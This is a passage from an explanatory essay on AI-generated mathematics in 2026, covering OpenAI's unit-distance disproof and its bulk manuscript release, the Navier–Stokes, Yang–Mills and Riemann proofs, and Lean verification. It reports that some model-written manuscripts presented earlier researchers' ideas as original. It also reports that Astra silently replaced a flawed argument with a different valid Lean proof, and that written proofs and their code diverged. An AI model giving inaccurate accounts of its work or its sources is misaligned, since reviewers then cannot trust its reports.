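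The original pattern is still unexplained. Zubrilina points out that elliptic curves make up a very small part of the weight 2 forms, and that her curve does not match theirs. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Yang-Hui He describes murmurations as an open conjecture that serious number theorists are still working on.

### Why people could find the reasons

The inputs made these results easier to interpret. Each of the dozen numbers that described a knot had a definition, so a mathematician who learned that three of them mattered could think about what they meant, whereas a pixel in a retinal photograph has no such meaning. The elliptic curve data had hundreds of dimensions, too many to picture, as Oliver noted in remarks reported by the University of Westminster (2024). But primes have a natural order, so the averages could be plotted on one graph.

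The mathematicians could also test their ideas quickly. The *Nature* team could train each network within hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and could generate thousands of awkward knots to search for counterexamples to their conjecture. He's team could recalculate their averages on fresh curves from a public database. By contrast, biologists who wanted to know how halicin works had to grow bacteria for weeks.

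Neither advantage would have mattered if the mathematicians had stopped at an accurate prediction. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He writes that "accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics". He and other researchers have proposed, half-jokingly, a "Birch Test" that requires an AI to make a discovery without human involvement, and he says no major conjecture has passed it. Murmurations failed because people chose the data and decided to average it. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted murmurations in the data they had in the 1950s.

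Both discoveries were therefore within human reach, and the models mainly gave people a reason to look. It is hard to tell how often this works, because failed attempts rarely become papers. Davis asked how many experiments with Bruhat graphs had led nowhere. The *Nature* team also acknowledges that its method needs large datasets and patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate, and many mathematical questions have neither.

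## OpenAI's 2026 proofs from single prompts

In the work on knots and elliptic curves, models made predictions and people wrote every proof, but in 2026 OpenAI's models began to write proofs themselves. OpenAI tested unreleased models on unsolved math problems and published the successes in May, August and October. In most cases a person asked a question and the model returned an argument, so these results test what a system can discover by only answering. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a weaker test because it used around 10,000 cooperating agents.

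### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of one unit has about 2n such pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair uses two points. If the grid is shrunk so that points 5 units apart become 1 unit apart, each point away from the edge has 12 partners, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the number of pairs rises to about 6n. Shrinking it by a factor of √325 instead gives 24 partners, since 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways. Larger grids allow further gains, but these grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

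OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart. Its proof gave no value for δ, according to the announcement quoted in tedsanders's Hacker News thread, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* gives δ as 0.014. At that value, the number of such pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, but any fixed δ > 0 refutes the conjecture.

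Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. The model drew on algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics but one with some connection to the problem, since even the square grid depends on how numbers split into sums of squares. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample, much as Go players had learned not to consider moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Scientific American that a problem can also stay unsolved because experts and students may spend less time on it once it has a reputation for being hard.

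Within about ten weeks, people had followed the model's argument and found new consequences of it. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, checked the proof, according to Live in the Future. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* notes that people also had to rewrite it to make it clear. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and by August OpenAI listed five papers that built on it. One of them, by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov, disproves another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. Roughly, the conjecture said that any large set of numbers has close to the maximum possible number of either different pairwise sums or different pairwise products. For instance, the set {1, 2, 4, 8} has only 7 different products but all 10 possible sums.

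### Ten results in August

At the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results, produced by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the figure as less than $2,000 per problem and points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. This time, people also worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean.

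Specialists cared about these problems. One concerns two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, and who play many rounds of a game at the same time. If they can win a single round with probability 0.9, their chance of winning ten separate rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Playing all the rounds at once lets them coordinate their answers across rounds, so it is not obvious that their chance of winning every round still shrinks exponentially as rounds are added. The model proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen recalls spending a couple of years on this subject in graduate school, and says of several of the ten problems that he feels "their importance in my bones".

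Within days, mathematicians complained that the model had used other people's ideas without credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which was presented as original in the manuscript. The other result shows that some groups (sets of mathematical objects with a rule for combining them) cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on these problems for at least a decade, but later corrected this claim. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's own mathematicians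 did their best with the attributions and blames the company's publicity.

If the main ideas were already in print, these two results were less out of reach for people than OpenAI had suggested. Still, nobody had put the ideas together, and combining known ideas can produce a new theorem. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary". The missing citations also made the proofs harder to understand, since a reader who knows that a step comes from an earlier paper can look up the explanation there.

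### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and arranged them in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already argued that AI's best results in mathematics prove only that such results are possible, and that judging AI's contribution also requires a "denominator". The October release supplied a rough one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the percentages on which these figures rest:

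| | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published groups of results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Claimed as full solutions | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Claimed as solutions of special cases | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| With a complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

So the model completely solved about one problem in seventeen, if all the claims hold up. The true rate could be higher, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. It could also be lower, because some published proofs may be wrong. The count of Lean proofs is also uncertain, because Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127, which would be 34% of the groups. OpenAI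 did not release data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fails on certain kinds of problem or more or less at random. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but such rates depend heavily on the choice of problems.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Seventeen faults among 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it covers only four days, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Leech and colleagues say that repairs on this scale are normal in research mathematics. They also warn that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems, which matters because Lean checks only the statement it is given. For example, any theorem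 about even numbers that are also odd would pass, since there are no such numbers.

Some of the results depend on one another. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They could have extended that result to fractions with a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's 62-page proof does not need one. However, it relies on two other new theorems from the same release, and a mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof. Nobody had confirmed those theorems when Leech and colleagues wrote.

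The reports disagree about whether OpenAI's new advisory group of outside mathematicians has confirmed the breakthroughs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that it has, while International Business Times says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since nine people could hardly have refereed 722 papers in the month or less that the group had existed.

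### How much one prompt leaves to the model

According to Engadget, OpenAI told Scientific American that it obtained nearly every paper by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one that proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. People also edited the zeta paper to make it more readable.

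The prompts seem to have contained little mathematics beyond the problem itself. One line that thezvi quotes told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Sutherland had said that most of the prompt for an earlier OpenAI proof was there to make the model put in enough effort. Such instructions can matter a great deal, because a model may stop early if it treats an open problem as hopeless. They give no hint about the solution, though, so they support the claim that the ideas came from the model. But Leech and colleagues could find prompts for only ten of the proofs, and the prompts for the others might have contained more mathematics.

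The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI could not have used thousands of agents per problem. These figures exclude failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, OpenAI made about 11 attempts for every published result, which together cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

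Over a million tokens of reasoning, a model can make many choices that nobody dictated. According to thezvi, the published summaries of the model's reasoning show that it spent much of its effort checking its own work. Gwern would count these choices as agency. A reasoning model answering one prompt is the middle arrangement on the scale of five. The model made all its choices in order to answer a question that a person had set, and it stopped making them when it delivered its answer.

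The word "agent" leaves open whether the model also had tools. An agent that can search the literature might find a forgotten paper that contains the main idea. One that can run Lean gets reliable corrections as it works, while one without tools has to rely on its own judgement. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the model to find out what it did. The company published summaries of the reasoning for only ten groups of results, and Leech and colleagues object to it calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

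Sutherland therefore advises treating any claim about solving problems in one attempt with a single agent as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. This doubt does not make the proofs less likely to be correct, because a Lean proof is just as valid if a hundred agents wrote it or a mathematician supplied the decisive hint. In either case, though, it would be much weaker evidence about what question answering can do. OpenAI's account has a little outside support. A user called Sauers, whom thezvi quotes, says that agents running on publicly available models had already solved some of the problems. That would make the claimed abilities more believable, but it would not show that one prompt was enough.

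Because the success rate was low, the method also depended on checking, to separate a few hundred good answers from thousands of failures. A model can do much of this sorting by flagging its own failed attempts, and Lean can do more of it without any mathematical insight. If neither check had been reliable, OpenAI would have needed experts to read thousands of plausible but mostly wrong papers.

### Understanding the Unique Games proof

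The best-documented attempt to understand one of the October proofs concerns the Unique Games Conjecture of the computer scientist Subhash Khot. It is about systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

with the unknowns taken modulo p, as in the solution counts for elliptic curves. Take p = 5 and the equations x₁ − x₂ = 2, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₃ − x₁ = 3. The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 6, which leaves remainder 1, so nobody can satisfy all three, although any two are easy to satisfy.

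If all the equations in a system can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find. An algorithm can choose a value for one unknown, use the equations to work out the others, and try another value if that fails. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes much harder when a few equations cannot be satisfied along with the rest. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy even 1% would be NP-hard for a large enough constant p, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

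Computer scientists care about the conjecture because it implies exact limits on how well any efficient method can approximate the best answer to many practical problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless all NP-hard problems of this kind turn out to be easy.

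A proof of this type translates a known NP-hard problem into equations, so that anyone who could solve the equations could solve the original problem. The translation writes each proposed solution in a redundant code, and each equation checks a small part of the result. In the Hadamard code, for example, the message 101 becomes 01011010. Each digit of the code corresponds to one way of selecting some, all or none of the message's three digits, and is 0 if the selected digits have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd. The digits for two selections determine the digit for a third, so comparing three positions can reveal a string that doesn't encode any message. Each equation in Unique Games contains only two unknowns, so each check can compare only two positions, which makes such strings much harder to detect.

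Earlier attempts at a proof used the Hadamard code or the much longer Long Code, and both approaches got stuck. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the model found a new tree-based code that avoids the limitations of both. Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, is a specialist there who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She thinks of the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test", meaning a check that compares positions separated by a small random change.

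OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, so experts had good grounds to believe it before they had read it. But Moshkovitz says the manuscript, like others in the release, is not especially readable to human mathematicians. She spent essentially all her time on it for several weeks, working with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with GPT-6 Astra. She gave two talks on the proof in Berkeley at the end of October and a three-hour lecture in Austin on 4 November, which nearly 200 people attended in person or online.

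The lecture explained what the new code is and why it succeeds where the old ones failed. It did not reach the soundness analysis, the part of the proof showing that false solutions cannot satisfy many equations. In mid-November specialists were still writing fuller accounts. So about four weeks after the release, people had a good part of the explanation but not yet a readable account of every step. Moshkovitz had also picked out two ingredients that she thinks are of interest elsewhere, one of them a trick for bounding a probability.

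This is a strong case of an answer that was out of reach in practice, since a leading specialist had worked towards it for some 17 years. The answer was not beyond human understanding, but it took several of the world's best-qualified people, one of whom had proposed the conjecture, to get that far in a month. They used a second AI system, Astra, to help them understand the first system's output, and they were expert enough to tell when Astra's explanations were wrong.

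Understanding can come faster when specialists work on a proof before it is announced. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no large speed advantage on most yes-or-no questions about random data. The company used an internal Claude model with its own software, so this was not clearly a single-prompt result. Before the announcement, specialists had read and understood the proof, and four of them had written an exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood it, but he believed it because of those specialists and a Lean certificate. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years.

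Few of the October proofs are likely to get as much attention as Unique Games. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post republished by Planet Musings (2026), says that most of the papers are extremely hard to read and that too few experts exist to verify them all and write shorter versions. If each of the 372 groups needed four experts for four weeks, the work would take well over a century of one person's time. Many will need less, and mathematicians could share the work widely, but Strassler fears that thousands of such papers may soon arrive every month. Newer results may also supersede older ones before anyone has understood them. The October release lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. This exponent measures how the number of steps grows with the size of the tables of numbers being multiplied. OpenAI has since claimed to have found its exact limit, according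 to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*.

### Who chose the questions

Mathematicians had posed these problems, some of them generations ago, and OpenAI gave thousands of them to a model to test it. The people who most wanted the answers, and could best judge them, had often not asked the model anything.

After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They warned that using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of research too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Hindustan Times reported that more than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by the October release. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that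 a group called the Association for Human Mathematics described that release as a demonstration of power and urged researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

Mathematicians publish open problems because they want solutions, and have never reserved them for particular people. This is a good answer to a complaint about ownership but a weaker answer to the letter, because a hard problem also gives people a reason to develop new methods, and they may stop once they hear that a machine has solved it. The record so far gives some support to both sides. The unit-distance disproof led to at least five papers in ten weeks, so a machine's answer can lead to further research. But that was one result, with nine mathematicians to check it, and for months no comparable result competed with it for attention.

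OpenAI responded by consulting the advisory group, whose members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, and by promising to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. It followed only part of the group's advice, since Engadget reports that it did not release the computing time for each problem. Conferences may help people understand the proofs, but they do not give mathematicians a say in which problems a company tries next.

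The dispute could also leave AI systems with fewer questions to work on. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has developed. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, contrary to centuries of open science. A system that doesn't choose its own topics depends on experts to say what is worth asking, so if they stop doing so in public, the companies will have to find questions elsewhere.

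## Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann: proofs checked by machine before people understood them

Half a century before OpenAI's October release, mathematicians accepted a proof that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring regions. A computer then spent over a thousand hours checking that none of these can occur in such a map, because anyone who can colour a slightly smaller map with four colours can also colour the whole map that way. So no map needs five colours.

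Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, so mathematicians needed evidence that the machine had worked properly, as they would for an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. After proving many theorems in the usual way, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write out, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

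In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four color theorem in Coq, a proof-checking language older than Lean. Mathematicians could now trust a general checker that people had used on many other theorems instead of programs written for this one problem, but the proof was no easier for a person to read through and understand.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

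Lean uses a small program called the kernel, which applies basic axioms of logic, to confirm that a proof has no gaps. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Unlike Simon, someone who writes a proof in Lean does not need a good record, because the kernel rejects a bad step whoever wrote it.

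A valid proof may still prove the wrong thing. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, use four criteria:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid.

Software can settle all but the first of these, which needs people who know the subject. How hard their job is depends on the problem. The Riemann hypothesis is short to state: if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem needs definitions of smoothness, energy and pressure, and a mistake in any of them could change the problem.

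Until recently, writing a long proof that a machine can check took years. Thomas Hales began formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, after referees could not fully certify it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. The work took him and his colleagues more than a decade. In September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company said the job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. An AI company can therefore publish a new result with a machine check before any referee has read it.

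### Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents and an unreadable paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, they can take the form

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

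You can write down a flow that does this and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but normally the force becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had found one. It is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

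OpenAI's staff did not need to know which answer was right. They asked some groups of agents to prove the versions of the problem in which flows always stay smooth, and other groups to prove the versions in which a flow breaks down. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity. After nearly 100 agents solved that one, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them the solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

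This arrangement has the most agency on the scale of five. Those agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) puts that at roughly 100 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without a break about 760 years to read. At OpenAI's public prices, the work would have cost $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), thousands of times the estimate for an average October result.

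People steered the work mostly by deciding where to concentrate effort. OpenAI says the mathematics in the follow-up prompts came from the agents. But the project began with a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and knowing that a problem can be solved is useful. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working towards the same result with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

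People with such tools were probably close to finding the answer themselves. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, to be solved next. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already found a singularity for forced fluids without viscosity.

The proof has been much harder to follow. Experts told NPR that the 166-page paper was virtually unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. Mathematicians nevertheless believed the result because GPT-6 Astra had taken another 17 hours to produce a Lean version, which compiled.

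A theorem can pass that check even when the written argument for it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The bad proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

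Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. One step of the proof solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a combination of derivatives. According to the paper, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ, but the code uses m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves of frequency k, and each extra derivative makes the bound on the waves shrink faster by one power of |k|. Solving the equation loses one power, which leaves a sum of terms of about 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in the code. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so this difference looks harmless. Another mismatch, in a bound involving pressure, is harder to assess because the code uses a different argument and a different bound.

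Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But someone who reads the 166 pages may be studying an argument that no person or machine has fully checked.

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time evaluating it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Its proof covers the versions of the problem that allow an outside force, but most people have the unforced version in mind. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a singularity without any force. Hindustan Times reported a few days later that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that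 their proof depends on.

### Yang–Mills: a committee accepts the code

On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions, but nobody had shown that it makes sense without approximations. OpenAI's result does not address the other half of the Millennium problem, which is to prove the mass gap (roughly, that the theory predicts no massless particles).

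OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They published the code, and said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

The physicists checked whether the code states the official problem correctly, which Lean leaves to people. This was probably harder here than for the Riemann hypothesis, because the official problem asks for a theory with properties at least as strong as those in certain published sets of axioms and does not supply a single formal statement. Deciding whether the code qualifies therefore takes judgement. Their approval also applies only to the code. If the code differs from the written proof, as it does for Navier–Stokes, the 1,147 written pages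 could still contain mistakes.

By the end of October, OpenAI had released too few details for outsiders to tell whether the proof came from one prompt or thousands of agents, or what hints people had supplied. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what systems that only answer questions can discover. It is better evidence about whether people understand what AI discovers, because even specialists OpenAI chose to examine the proof accepted it without fully following it.

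Tadeusz Balaban laid much of the groundwork for the Yang–Mills proof in the 1980s. He studied the theory on a grid of points and tried to control what happens as the grid becomes finer. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was delayed mainly because too few people were willing or able to do the work. Witten thinks a proof of the mass gap is still far off because there is no similar groundwork for it.

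### Riemann: seventeen million lines of code

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the primes can be spread among the whole numbers. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula estimates that number to within about 1.1 million.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and found no comments. Alpöge's note put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure before he said it was a joke.

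The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's work on a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how many solutions an equation can have modulo a prime. For elliptic curves, this limit keeps a₅₃ between −14 and 14. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions.

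Anything like a repeated zero is hard to find among the whole numbers, because the idea depends on differentiation. In passages from the note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that ideas from a toy problem led him and Claude to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain needed about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge says that this suggestion alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

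By his account, he steered Claude over many turns. He chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done this alone. But the evidence shows only that this proof had a mathematician's help, not that every such proof would need it.

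An earlier experiment gives some idea of what Claude could do with less help. In August, Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how Claude generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann conjectured they all lie, a large advance on the previous record of about 42%. This was much closer to question answering than Alpöge's collaboration, although Claude still had a lot of agency. The experiment does not show how much Alpöge's guidance added, because he worked with a later model.

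The checks on the full proof were unusually thorough. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that its main theorem was exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several kernels accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the result.

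In a footnote, Alpöge said that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". According to Maier, nobody could then explain the proof from beginning to end. Of the three results, this is the clearest example of an answer that people knew to be right but had not followed.

People might have been able to prove the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician, has a 940-page draft of a separate proof, written without AI, which he says is far from ready. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, doubts that it will succeed.

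The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predated AI. They require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### Is a certified truth enough?

If a discovery is any result that is new, true and significant, the Riemann proof is one even if nobody understands it. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without knowing why it holds. Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to establish Robin's inequality. According to the inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × n × log(log n), where log is the natural logarithm.

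Many mathematicians think that learning the Riemann hypothesis is true gave them only a small part of what they wanted, because almost nobody had doubted it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told The New York Times. He was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. He had made a similar complaint about Navier–Stokes, telling NPR that the point was the human understanding behind the answer.

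Maynard also signed the Fields medallists' open letter of 11 September against AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks, which the signatories called "detrimental to the science of mathematics". (NPR counted 25 signatories that month, but later reports give 28.) Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern about rushed announcements, but reply that anyone with access to the models can now attack famous problems, so the work will continue whether or not anyone approves. This is a fair point about what the letter can achieve, but it does not answer the complaint that the practice does harm.

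The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a more practical argument for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He says that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot ask for the answers they need and leave the reasons to someone else. This matters a great deal for systems that only answer questions, because they depend on people to ask good ones. A mathematician who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true can stop listing it as an assumption, but has no new reason to think that theta lifts might help with some other problem.

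Cohn's argument shows that answers alone will not be enough for long, but a certified answer can still be useful in the meantime because certification can make understanding easier to pursue. Someone who spends a year on a long proof normally risks finding a fatal mistake near the end, whereas anyone who studies Alpöge's Lean code can be almost certain that it contains none. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, Calegari welcomed the proof but insisted that understanding is the goal. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge, who in his view had taken the right book from a library that holds every possible book and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense.

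### Digesting a proof

Terence Tao said that the Riemann proof would take time to digest, although it helps to have a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Digesting a proof means turning a correct but rough proof into ideas that people can explain, shorten and use elsewhere. People who find a proof themselves do some of this along the way, as they gain expertise, learn which approaches fail and notice new questions. Tao warns that people can miss these benefits when AI helps with the proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his suggestion that machines could fill libraries with rough proofs for people to refine.

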